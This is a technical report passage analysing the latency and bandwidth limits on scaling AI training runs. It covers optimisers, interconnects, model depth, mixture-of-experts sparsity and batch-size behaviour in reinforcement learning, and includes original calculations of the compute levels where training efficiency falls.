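In the optimistic case, optimisers could keep improving. If better optimisers doubled the critical batch every three years while compute grew fivefold a year, the effect would be the same as raising the batch exponent by 0.14. Added to the 0.23 that researchers have measured for AdamW, this would still leave the exponent below the 0.5 needed to keep the number of steps constant, but the wall would be too far off to matter in practice. The Gauss-Newton experiments suggest that existing optimisers use only part of the available curvature information. The gain from the hypersphere method also grew with scale, from almost nothing for the smallest models to a 1.58-fold saving in compute over Muon at 6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

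*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports that Muon's lead over AdamW in pretraining loss narrows as models grow, if the number of tokens per parameter stays the same. Beyond 2.4 billion training tokens, models pretrained with AdamW also did better after fine-tuning and forgot less of what they had learned before. A developer might therefore choose AdamW even if Muon allowed larger batches.

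Tuning affects these trends too. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) cites one study in which Muon saved about 10 per cent of the compute at scale, and another in which Muon and Shampoo saved 30 to 40 per cent with better scaling of weight decay. The hypersphere method fell to 0.70 times Muon's efficiency at the largest scale when the researchers left out its rules for adjusting the learning rate. A narrowing lead in loss is also weak evidence about the critical batch size, since one optimiser can do no better than another with small batches and still make better use of large ones.

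A forecast can reasonably allow for a threefold larger critical batch with Muon or SOAP, without changing the exponent. With fivefold annual compute growth and a batch exponent of 0.23, this would replace about two and a half years of the step-speed increases the forecast otherwise requires. Justifying a higher exponent would take retuned sweeps at several data budgets, which the hypersphere researchers left for future work because of the cost.

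## What does the correction assume about chips, networks and model shape?

Optimisers determine how many steps a run needs, while the chips, the network between them and the number of layers in the model determine how quickly a cluster can take each step. The published limits are based on Nvidia chips released between 2017 and 2022 and on a rule for model depth fitted to models from 2022, so newer hardware and model designs could change the limits.

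### Bandwidth and latency

The time to send a message is a fixed delay, the latency, plus the size of the message divided by the bandwidth. Suppose a link has a latency of 10 microseconds and carries 450 gigabytes per second, about the speed of an H100's connection to other chips in its server. Adding a second link in parallel cuts the time for a 45-megabyte message from 110 microseconds to 60, but the time for a 45-kilobyte message only from 10.1 microseconds to 10.05.

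*Dion3* (2026) reports a test of this on four H100s. An exchange in which every chip sent data to every other took about 25 microseconds however small the messages were. The links reached 80 to 90 per cent of their peak speed only when each carried 16 to 32 megabytes.

Adding chips also adds links and memory, so a cluster's total bandwidth grows with its size. Extra chips therefore still shorten a training step beyond the utilisation cliff. At the latency wall they no longer do, and they can even lengthen the step because messages may have to pass through more switches.

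Current training runs are far from the latency limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that a typical matrix multiplication on one A100 took about 1 millisecond during the training of Falcon-180B, a 2023 language model. That is over 100 times their 9-microsecond minimum.

### What the latency estimates contain

Both published estimates start from 4.5 microseconds for a tiny matrix multiplication on an A100, but they add different allowances for the network. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simple allowance brings the total to 36 microseconds per layer and step.

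Epoch AI models the network delay in more detail. After each multiplication, chips have to sum their partial results and share the total, an operation called an all-reduce. For three chips in one server, figures from NCCL, Nvidia's communication software, give 9.2 microseconds per all-reduce. Together, these delays make up two-thirds of Epoch AI's 110 microseconds per layer. Between servers, messages pass through a tree of switches, and each doubling of the number of servers adds 10 microseconds to each all-reduce. The figure of 400 microseconds per layer assumes 16 servers per all-reduce, or about 50 microseconds per multiplication.

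The next table is an original calculation of how these figures affect the latency wall. It uses Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's three-month run, batch of 4 million tokens and 100 layers. In the last column, the batch size and layer count start at those values for the reference run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP and grow from there.

| Delays included | Microseconds per layer and step | Wall, batch and depth growing equally (FLOP) | Wall, batch exponent 0.235 (FLOP) |
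|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication only | 18 | 9 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³⁴ |
| Multiplication and simple network allowance | 36 | 2 × 10³¹ | 2 × 10³³ |
| All-reduce within a server | 110 | 2 × 10³⁰ | 1 × 10³² |
| All-reduce across 16 servers | 400 | 2 × 10²⁹ | 5 × 10³⁰ |

The highest of these latencies, 400 microseconds, is the least certain. Epoch AI counts four all-reduces per layer in its appendix instead of eight, which would halve the latency and roughly triple the wall it implies. The network layout matters about as much. If every server were directly connected to every other, the same formula would give 21 microseconds per multiplication instead of 50, and the wall would be about four times higher.

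### Latencies measured in 2026

Standard software can be slower than either estimate assumes. *NCCLbpf* (2026) reports about 32 microseconds for small messages among eight of Nvidia's B300 chips in one server. Adding 4.5 microseconds for the multiplication would put the wall at about 1.4 × 10³⁰ FLOP, if batch and depth grow equally. But much of such a delay can come from software rather than the links between chips. In the test on four H100s, the host processor spent 15 to 17 of the 25 microseconds launching the operation.

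Shen, Korzh and colleagues (2026), in *Every Microsecond Matters*, measured how far better software can reduce the delay. They used Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips connected by NVLink, the company's fast chip-to-chip link. The hardware minimum for an all-reduce was 1.4 microseconds, made up of two trips to a chip's cache at 0.3 microseconds each and one write to another chip at 0.8 microseconds.

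Existing methods make the chips wait at barriers until each has received a signal from all the others, and each barrier takes more than a microsecond. Shen and colleagues avoided barriers, for example by sending a marker with the data so that the receiver can detect when it has arrived. On four chips, this cut the average time for small messages from 11 microseconds to 2.4. With 64 chips, the fastest versions still took only about 70 per cent longer than the hardware minimum for the smallest messages.

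If each all-reduce took 2.4 microseconds, a multiplication and its communication would take 6.9 microseconds instead of 9, and the wall would rise from 2 × 10³¹ to 4 × 10³¹ FLOP. Even reducing the all-reduce time to the hardware minimum would raise the wall only to 5 × 10³¹ FLOP, because the multiplication would then account for three-quarters of the delay.

These measurements cover one rack, and a run near the wall would need many racks. *Zero-SM NCCL* (2026) reports 15.9 microseconds for a one-way transfer between servers and 16.7 over NVLink. Its method frees the chips' arithmetic units from communication work and suits large messages, but has a higher minimum delay.

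### Why bandwidth and latency have to improve together

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month training runs on H100s with several hypothetical improvements. The table shows the utilisation cliff for each. The dates are original calculations for dense models and assume that training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4.

| Hardware | Dense models (FLOP) | Trend reaches it | Sparse models (FLOP) |
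|---|---|---|---|
| H100 servers with ordinary links | 2 × 10²⁸ | October 2027 | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| All latencies cut to a tenth | 1 × 10²⁹ | October 2028 | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| NVLink speed between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ | September 2029 | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ | September 2032 | 1 × 10³² |
| A tenth of the latency, unlimited network bandwidth | 9 × 10³¹ | January 2033 | 6 × 10³² |

For dense models, lower latency alone raises the limit fivefold and faster links alone raise it 20-fold. Together they raise it 2,500-fold, far more than the 100-fold product of the separate gains.

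With ordinary links, cutting a 9-microsecond delay to 0.9 saves little, because the smallest piece of work that an H100 server can do efficiently takes 104 microseconds. Faster links allow much smaller pieces. With the links in Nvidia's H100 SuperPOD, the side of the weight block falls from 26,400 to 5,900. The weights then fit in the chips' on-board memory, which cuts the minimum number of tokens from 591 to 16.

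The arithmetic for such a piece takes only 0.14 microseconds. Bandwidth alone would now allow an efficient run of 10³⁴ FLOP, but the server would spend nearly all its time waiting on the 9-microsecond delay. That delay limits efficient runs to 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP under Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula. Cutting the delay to a tenth raises the limit 100-fold, because the limit is inversely proportional to the square of the delay.

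They think a tenfold cut in latency, to 0.9 microseconds, is about the most that present technology could achieve, since that is only several times as long as one access to a chip's main memory. Such a cut would raise the latency wall 100-fold, to 2 × 10³³ FLOP.

### Faster arithmetic can lower the limit

In the simulations, utilisation starts to fall at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP on A100s but at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP on the newer H100s. An H100 server does arithmetic about three times as fast as an A100 server, but its network and memory are only about twice as fast. It therefore needs larger pieces of work to keep utilisation high, and a training run can supply only a limited number of them.

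The formula for the utilisation cliff shows how strong this effect is. If arithmetic speed doubles and bandwidth stays the same, the side of the smallest efficient block and the number of tokens both double. The piece is then eight times as large, so a chip that is twice as fast takes four times as long to process it. The cliff varies with the inverse square of that time, so it falls to a sixteenth of its previous value. If arithmetic speed and bandwidth both double, the piece stays the same size and takes half as long, so the cliff rises fourfold.

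Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can have the second effect, because each link then also carries twice as many numbers per second. The chips get the full gain only if they also exchange gradients and intermediate results in 8 bits.

Neither change reduces latency, so latency takes up a larger share of a faster chip's time. If the arithmetic for a piece takes 104 microseconds and latency adds 9, the server waits for 8 per cent of the time. If arithmetic becomes ten times faster for the same piece, the server waits for 46 per cent of the time. The latency wall is unchanged, but a developer needs fewer chips to reach it.

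### Racks, TPUs and wafers

The GB200 rack joins 72 chips at NVLink speed, compared with eight in an H100 server. An original calculation estimates how much this could help by applying Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula to the whole rack as one unit, as they do for a server. The rack does 9 × 10¹⁶ multiply-adds per second in 16-bit arithmetic, its memory moves 576 terabytes per second, and each chip has a 400-gigabit link to other racks.

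The smallest efficient piece then takes 31 microseconds instead of 104, and the cliff rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, runs would reach the cliff in spring 2029 instead of October 2027. The later GB300 rack has 800-gigabit links, which would raise the cliff to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, close to the point where latency becomes the main limit.

These results are fragile because the cliff depends on the fourth power of link speed. If the links run at 80 per cent of their rated speed, the cliff falls by more than half. In the scenarios with fast links, the simulator also gave limits six to eight times lower than the formula's.

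Other designs relax different constraints.

| Technology | What it relaxes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Racks of 72 or more Nvidia chips | Bandwidth between chips | Slower links and higher latency between racks |
| Google's TPU networks | Bandwidth across thousands of chips | Latency between distant chips |
| Wafer-scale chips | Memory bandwidth and latency within the wafer | Links between wafers |
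| Lower-precision arithmetic | Arithmetic speed and bandwidth | Latency |
| All-reduces without barriers | Latency within a rack | Latency of multiplications and between racks |

Google's Ironwood TPU, announced in 2025, can link 9,216 chips in a three-dimensional grid where each chip connects to its neighbours. If the grid is roughly cubic and its opposite faces are connected, a message takes about 30 hops to travel between the most distant chips. Engineers can keep most communication between neighbours, but an all-reduce over the whole grid has to cover that distance.

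Cerebras makes a chip from an entire silicon wafer, so data moves between its cores without leaving the silicon. Its WSE-3 has 44 gigabytes of memory beside the cores, enough for 44 billion 8-bit parameters. The dense model at the H100 cliff has 13 trillion parameters and would need about 300 wafers for its weights alone, so training speed would again depend on the network between wafers.

### Shallower and wider models

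Depth affects the wall as strongly as latency does. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how to divide parameters between depth and width, so they took their depth rule from the Chinchilla models. In full, it is:

layers = 3.67 × (parameters in millions)^0.27

The fit is close, but it describes the shapes DeepMind chose, which aren't necessarily the best ones.

Later studies reach different conclusions about whether models should be shallower. Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, compared 30 transformers with 17 million to 7 billion parameters and found that the best depth grows as the 0.12 power of compute and the best width as the 0.34 power. Beyond a certain depth, further layers increased the loss. At about 7 billion parameters, a 32-layer model had a loss 0.12 lower than a 64-layer one. The shallower model had 7 per cent more parameters, but by the Chinchilla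 loss formula given earlier, that explains only about 0.005 of the difference.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) instead predicts that the best ratio of width to depth doesn't change with model size, which implies that depth grows as the cube root of the number of parameters. The shapes of several model families, including GPT-3, are close to this prediction. But *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) points out that existing theory could not justify a fixed ratio as the best use of compute.

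The following original calculation shows how the disagreement affects the wall, using a batch exponent of 0.235 and a reference run with 100 layers.

| Depth rule | Depth as a power of parameters | Latency wall (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio of width to depth | 0.33 | 4 × 10³² |
| Fit to the Chinchilla models | 0.27 | 2 × 10³³ |
| Fahim and Karim, by compute | 0.24 | 5 × 10³³ |
| Fahim and Karim, by parameters | 0.15 | 1 × 10³⁵ |

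Fahim and Karim's results appear in two rows because their exponents don't fit the Chinchilla rule. The number of parameters is roughly proportional to depth times the square of width, so their results imply that parameters grow as the 0.80 power of compute rather than Chinchilla's 0.5 power. The third row keeps their relation between depth and compute, and the fourth keeps the relation between depth and parameters.

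Tuning may account for some of the disagreement. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that CompleteP, a method that adjusts training settings to a model's depth, can make additional shapes compute-efficient. A deep model trained without such adjustments may perform worse than it could. Epoch AI also cites evidence that removing up to half of the middle layers from trained transformers did little damage. This doesn't show that a model could learn equally well with half the layers from the start, and Epoch AI left that possibility out of its forecast.

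Suppose a developer halves the depth from 100 layers to 50 and makes the layers wider, so that the number of parameters stays the same. With a batch of 4 million tokens and 9 microseconds per multiplication, the original calculation goes as follows:

- Minimum step time: 4 × 50 × 9 microseconds = 1.8 milliseconds, instead of 3.6.
- Steps in three months: 4.4 billion, instead of 2.2 billion.
- Tokens: 1.8 × 10¹⁶, which is enough for 880 trillion parameters.
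- Latency wall: 9 × 10³¹ FLOP, four times as high.

Like doubling the batch, halving the depth is worth 10 months at fivefold annual growth in compute. The wider model may learn less from the same compute, but it can still reach a lower loss by using more. If reducible loss falls as the 1/6 power of compute, four times the compute lowers it by 21 per cent. At the wall, halving the depth would therefore lower the final loss unless it raised the reducible loss by more than about 26 per cent at equal compute.

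### Do sparse models tolerate larger batches?

*Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) reports that, for a fixed amount of training compute, larger and sparser mixture-of-experts models reach a lower loss, ignoring memory and communication overhead. Developers therefore have a reason to make models sparser even if sparsity makes the work harder to divide across chips.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the critical batch size grows as the square root of the sparsity factor, the ratio of total experts to experts used per token. A model with a sparsity factor of 64 could then use a batch eight times as large as a dense model's. They had no measurements to support this assumption and say the true relation is unknown.

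*Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a much weaker effect. Its 1,800 training runs covered models with up to 6 billion parameters and sparsity factors from 1 to 32. The optimal batch grew as the 0.52 power of training tokens but only the 0.084 power of the sparsity factor. At a factor of 64, that would make the batch 1.4 times as large, rather than eight times.

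One explanation is that sparsity helps only part of the model. Khona and colleagues note that if each token uses 8 of 256 experts, each expert processes about 3 per cent of the batch. Even a very large batch is therefore modest for the experts, which often hold more than 90 per cent of the parameters. The layers that every token passes through still process the whole batch, so they reach their limit first.

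The effect on the wall depends on how much data a sparse model needs. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume 20 tokens per parameter, counting all experts, which makes the wall proportional to the square of the batch divided by the sparsity factor. Under their square-root rule, the batch grows with the square root of the sparsity factor, so the wall stays the same. With Tian and colleagues' exponent, a sparsity factor of 64 would instead lower the wall about 32-fold. If a sparse model needs 20 tokens per active parameter, counting only the parameters each token uses, the same factor and exponent would double the wall.

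Tian and colleagues measured the optimal batch size rather than the critical batch size, and they used only one architecture and one optimiser, Muon. On held-out data, a law that ignored sparsity predicted batch sizes almost as well as one that included it. The evidence against a square-root effect is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular small effect.

### Training on more tokens

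Overtraining adds steps and also makes the model smaller, so each layer has less work to divide among chips. Larger batches can offset part of this if the amount of data determines the useful batch size. Tian and colleagues' results support that condition, because at a fixed level of sparsity, the number of tokens predicted the optimal batch size better than compute or model size did.

A run with 100 times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters has ten times the tokens and a tenth of the parameters of a Chinchilla-optimal run with the same compute. If the critical batch size scales with tokens to the 0.52 power, as the optimal batch size does, it grows 3.3-fold and the run needs three times as many steps. By the Chinchilla depth rule, the smaller model has 46 per cent fewer layers. The minimum run time therefore rises by about 60 per cent, whereas it would rise more than fivefold if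 the batch could not grow (an original calculation).

### What the models leave out

Most of the omissions make the limits look too high.

| Omission or simplification | Estimate affected | Effect on the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers never fail | Erdil and Schneider-Joseph | Too high |
| Every expert receives the same number of tokens | Erdil and Schneider-Joseph | Too high |
| Each token uses only one expert | Erdil and Schneider-Joseph | Too high |
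| Attention needs no extra data movement | Erdil and Schneider-Joseph | Too high |
| Utilisation doesn't fall as the cluster grows | Epoch AI | Too high |
| Medium-sized messages are as fast as small ones | Epoch AI | Too high |
| The network can't add numbers in transit | Erdil and Schneider-Joseph | Too low |
| Developers don't undertrain models to save time | Epoch AI | Slightly too low |

Failures become frequent in clusters of millions of chips. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a model of AI infrastructure, treats chip failures as independent events with a constant rate. On that assumption, if each chip failed once every five years on average, a cluster of 6 million would have a failure about every 26 seconds, or every 210 steps at the H100 cliff. Losing one second to each failure would take up 4 per cent of the run, but if each recovery stopped the whole cluster for half a minute, almost no time would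 be left for training. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect the problem to be difficult but probably manageable.

Uneven routing slows a sparse model because a layer can't finish before its busiest expert. If that expert receives 1.5 times the average number of tokens, the experts' part of the layer takes 1.5 times as long. The less busy experts may also have too little work to run efficiently. *Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with Tarragon* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-MoE processed 821 tokens together during inference, rather than training, most experts received fewer than 200, while an A100 needed roughly 256 to 512 per expert to work efficiently.

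Switches that add numbers in transit have the opposite effect, because they can roughly halve the data each chip has to receive in an all-reduce. This matters most where network bandwidth sets the limit. Under the formula for the cliff, doubling the effective network bandwidth would raise the limit 16-fold, unless memory bandwidth or latency became the tighter constraint first.

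## Does the correction carry over to reinforcement learning?

The published limits all describe pretraining, where the text exists before the run starts. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training data. It makes many attempts (rollouts) at a set of problems, a program or another model scores each attempt, and the optimiser makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The serial work in each step therefore includes generating the attempts, which the formulas for the latency wall leave out.

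This omission matters more as reinforcement learning takes a larger share of training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from early 2025, used 100,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning, or 3.75 per cent of its pretraining compute. It also reports that reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and by a similar factor from Grok 3 to Grok 4. If R1-Zero's reinforcement learning compute grew tenfold and its pretraining compute stayed the same, reinforcement learning would make up 27 per cent of the total. About a quarter is therefore a reasonable guess for a frontier model in 2026, but a weak one, since a second tenfold increase would raise the share to 79 per cent.

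Reinforcement learning takes up a smaller share of a developer's FLOP than of its chip-time, because chips do little arithmetic per second while they generate text. In the experiments in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), generation took about 80 per cent of the chip-time when models learned to carry out tasks in a computer terminal. Generating a token takes only a third as much arithmetic as training on it. By these figures, a chip does about a twelfth as much arithmetic per second when generating as when training. If a developer spends 27 per cent of its chip-time on reinforcement learning, and the updates run as efficiently as pretraining, the cluster performs 20 per cent fewer FLOP than if it spent all its time on pretraining (an original calculation). At fivefold annual growth, this reduction is equivalent to a delay of less than two months.

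### The time it takes to write an attempt

A language model generates one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. If each reinforcement learning attempt takes an hour and every update waits for the attempts to finish, a 90-day run can have at most 2,160 steps (90 × 24). The pretraining example based on Llama 3.1 405B had 975,000 steps in 68 days, and very large pretraining runs would need millions.

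The next table, calculated for this report, shows how the number of steps depends on the length of the attempts. It compares an assumed speed of 100 tokens per second with the fastest speed that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's latency figures allow. At that fastest speed, each token takes 1.8 milliseconds, because it needs one forward pass with two multiplications in each of 100 layers, and each multiplication takes 9 microseconds.

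| Tokens per attempt | Time at 100 tokens per second | Steps in 90 days | Minimum time | Steps in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 2.7 minutes | 48,600 | 29 seconds | 270,000 |
| 64,000 | 11 minutes | 12,150 | 1.9 minutes | 67,500 |
| 360,000 | 1 hour | 2,160 | 11 minutes | 12,000 |
| 2 million | 5.6 hours | 389 | 1 hour | 2,160 |

Even at minimum latency, a step with 64,000-token attempts takes 32,000 times as long as the shortest possible pretraining step. Real steps take longer because the update can't start until the slowest attempt in the batch finishes, and because agents have to wait for the programs they run.

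These quantities also limit how much compute a run can use:

largest run = 8 × parameters × attempts per step × tokens per second × run time

The factor of eight is the sum of two operations per active parameter per token for writing and six for training, and the speed is the number of tokens per second in a single attempt. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, 8,192 attempts per step and 100 tokens per second, a 90-day run can use at most 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1 per cent of the estimated total for Grok 4. Because the model's size is already fixed when reinforcement learning begins, this limit is proportional to batch size and run time, whereas the latency wall grows with their squares.

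The formula doesn't include the length of an attempt, because attempts that are twice as long double the compute per step but halve the number of steps. Longer attempts let a run use more compute only if they make it worthwhile to have more attempts in each step. A run can also use more compute with a larger model, faster generation or overlapping steps.

### How many attempts per step are useful?

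Reinforcement learning once provided the best evidence that batches could become very large. McCandlish and colleagues described a Dota 2 agent that learned from more than a million timesteps per batch, with tens of thousands of games running in parallel. They expected gradients to be noisier in complex reinforcement learning than in other training because the environment is random and it is hard to tell which actions earned the reward.

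Language models today use far fewer attempts, but each attempt is long. A batch of 2,048 attempts of up to 14,000 tokens each can contain 29 million tokens, more than Llama 3.1 405B's largest pretraining batch. However, an attempt usually gets only one score, so those tokens carry much less information about how to update the model than the same number of pretraining tokens.

Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with batches of 512, 768 and 2,048 attempts. They fitted a curve to each run's success rate on held-out problems to estimate its ceiling.

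| Attempts per step | Estimated ceiling | Chip-hours to half of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 60.5% | 2,800 |
| 768 | 61.0% | 2,500 |
| 2,048 | 64.5% | 10,900 |

The largest batch learned more slowly at first but reached a higher ceiling, and the gap between ceilings exceeds the 2-point margin of error that the team estimated from repeated runs. It also avoided the early stagnation that the team saw on other tests with smaller batches. The largest run took 7,400 steps and 100,000 chip-hours. A pretraining forecast has no equivalent of batch size changing the ceiling, because the trade-off formula assumes every batch size can eventually reach the same loss.

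Tuning could explain part of the slow start. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters until it solved about 77 per cent of problems from a mathematics competition, always on the same number of chips. Doubling the batch without raising the learning rate increased the number of attempts needed by 67 per cent. When they scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, doubling the batch did not increase the number of attempts over a wide range of batch sizes.

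| Attempts per step | Steps | Total attempts | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 200 | 102,000 | 13.6 |
| 1,024 | 120 | 123,000 | 11.9 |
| 8,192 | 15 | 123,000 | 8.4 |
| 16,384 | 12 | 197,000 | 14.7 |
| 32,768 | 6 | 197,000 | 14.0 |

Increasing the batch size up to 8,192 attempts saved time even on fixed hardware, because generating many attempts together uses the chips better. Beyond that size, the model needed 1.6 times as many attempts to reach the target. From this, we used the 2018 trade-off formula to calculate a critical batch of roughly 27,000 to 55,000 attempts. The true figure could be higher, because the two largest runs had already passed the target when tested, scoring 79.6 and 78.0 per cent.

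A second study, *Two Clocks* (Li, Quan and colleagues, 2026), found much lower values. The team mainly trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with batches of 512 to 8,192 attempts and about 98,000 attempts per run. They split each batch into eight parts and made one update on each. The critical batch fell from about 9,000 to 2,000 attempts as the learning rate rose tenfold. These values count the full batch, meaning all the attempts generated before the weights change, and each update used an eighth of it. The serial limit depends on the full batch, because that determines how often the run has to stop to generate new attempts.

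The two results don't necessarily conflict, since the models, learning rates and number of updates per batch all differ. But they show that a critical batch size means little without the learning rate used to measure it. Li, Quan and colleagues didn't search for the best learning rate at each batch size, so their critical batch size isn't the same quantity as the 2018 one.

The supply of problems may set another limit. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used about 120,000 chip-hours to compare ways of dividing a fixed number of attempts between problems, attempts per problem and steps. The experiments covered three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and batches of up to 65,536 attempts. The best number of attempts per problem rose with the compute budget and then levelled off. With 32 problems per step, 512 attempts per problem remained better than 2,048, so the best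 batch was about 16,000 attempts. Cheng and colleagues attribute the plateau to training a fixed model on a fixed set of problems. If they are right, developers need more problems as well as more chips to use larger batches, much as the useful batch size in pretraining seems to depend on the amount of text.

The plateau can also come much earlier. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the share of violations a model caught at 90 per cent precision rose from 18 to 85 per cent as the batch grew from 128 to 2,048, but didn't improve further at 4,096.

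### Longer tasks make gradients noisier

Wei and colleagues measured how the gradient noise scale depends on task length in two simulated control problems. As the number of actions per attempt rose from 5 to 200, the noise scale grew almost in proportion, from 13 to 533 for balancing a pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 for a running robot. Their theory gives the same growth as an upper bound when each attempt earns a single score between 0 and 1.

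If language models behave in the same way, making attempts ten times longer would allow about ten times as many attempts per step. A 90-day run could then use ten times as much compute. But the extra attempts would only cancel the extra noise, and the run would have a tenth as many steps. As tasks get longer, compute could therefore stay on its forecast trend while progress per month slows.

The evidence for language models is indirect. Wei and colleagues compared training with and without a critic, a second network that predicts the score and so reduces noise. In mathematics, the critic's advantage disappeared at 256 to 1,024 attempts per step, depending on how heavily training relied on the critic. In terminal tasks with up to 64 turns, it disappeared at 2,048. This is consistent with longer tasks having a larger useful batch, but the two experiments also used different models and rewards.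 The comparison also shows that a critic can reduce the number of attempts needed per step.

### Training on attempts from older weights

Developers can avoid much of the waiting by overlapping generation with training. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, some chips keep generating attempts while others update the weights, so an update uses attempts from a slightly older version of the model. The lag, or staleness, is the number of updates made since that version. If an attempt takes an hour and training still works with a lag of eight updates, the cluster can make eight updates an hour, or 17,280 in 90 days instead of 2,160.

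The following original calculation applies this to the model with 100 billion active parameters, writing at 100 tokens per second.

| Attempts per step | Tolerated lag (updates) | Largest run in 90 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | Updates wait | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| 8,192 | 8 | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 32,768 | 8 | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 8,192 | 256 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |

A lag of eight is realistic at small scale. Khatri and colleagues found that maximum lags of four and eight worked equally well, and used eight in their recommended method. Their system sends new weights to the generating chips as soon as the weights are ready, even in the middle of an attempt, so the later parts of an attempt can come from newer weights than the earlier parts.

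Other experiments failed at similar lags. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that collapsed at a lag of ten, after a small number of attempts came to dominate the updates. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies GRPO, a common method that scores each attempt relative to others at the same problem. It attributes differences in the lag at which training collapses to how far the model has moved, which depends on the learning rate as well as the lag. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters trained stably when the generating chips received new weights every 16 updates, but collapsed after 320 updates when they received them every 32. At twice the learning rate, the longest stable interval was between 8 and 16 updates.

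This result weakens the case for overlap. If eight times the lag requires an eighth of the learning rate, a run makes eight times as many updates, but each is an eighth as large, so the model moves about as far per day as before. Overlapping steps would then let a developer use more chips, but with much the same diminishing returns as using a larger batch.

Better methods can relax this limit. Khatri and colleagues list a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is above Song and colleagues' boundary for a lag of eight, yet their runs were stable. Their loss limits the influence of tokens whose probability has changed a lot since the model wrote them. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces collapse to a narrow group of updates, which lower the probability of tokens from failed attempts when the current model has already become unlikely to write those tokens. Otherwise, older attempts still contain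 useful information.

*Prosperity before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2026) reports the most favourable result. With its modified method, models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters did as well when trained on attempts at least 256 updates old as on fresh ones. This is good evidence that a lag of eight isn't a fundamental limit. It doesn't show that a much larger run could tolerate a lag of 256, since the tolerated lag also depends on the learning rate and on how quickly the model is changing.

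Some of the lag is avoidable. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the lag that builds up while the model writes an attempt from the lag added while the finished attempt waits in a queue. Better scheduling can reduce the lag from queueing, but only faster generation or shorter attempts can reduce the rest.

A developer can also make several updates on each batch of attempts, which creates lag even without overlap. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025), two to eight updates per batch worked only with extra measures to keep training stable. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that accuracy fell for every method tested when updates per batch rose from 4 to 16. All runs made 1,600 updates, so this increase cut the rounds of generation from 400 to 100. Developers can therefore accept some loss of accuracy to get fewer serial rounds.

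### Which parts a forecast can reuse

| Part of the pretraining correction | Use in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Growth rate of raw compute | Reusable with lower average utilisation |
| Trade-off between steps and data | Similar shape in small experiments, but the ceiling can depend on batch size |
| Batch exponent | Needs new measurements, in attempts |
| Chinchilla rule | Not applicable, because the model's size is already fixed |
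| Minimum step time | Replace with the time per attempt divided by the tolerated lag |
| Limit on run length | Reusable, but pretraining and reinforcement learning share the time |

Reserving time for reinforcement learning changes the pretraining forecast. If a developer has nine months and reserves three for reinforcement learning, pretraining has to finish in six. With a fixed batch size and depth, the latency wall falls to (6 ÷ 9)², or 44 per cent, of its nine-month value. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it would reach the lower wall six months earlier than the nine-month one.

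The batch exponent is the most important missing number. None of these studies measured how the critical batch grows with compute while retuning the learning rate and holding the length of attempts constant. Such a study would also need to vary the lag, because overlap and larger batches both run more attempts at once. A forecast that multiplied their separate gains could therefore count the same benefit twice.

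The existing experiments are also small. Khatri and colleagues' largest run on the 8-billion-parameter model used at most about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, assuming 2,048 attempts per step and 16,384 tokens per attempt. If a quarter of a 10²⁸ FLOP run went to reinforcement learning, that phase would use about 160,000 times as much compute.
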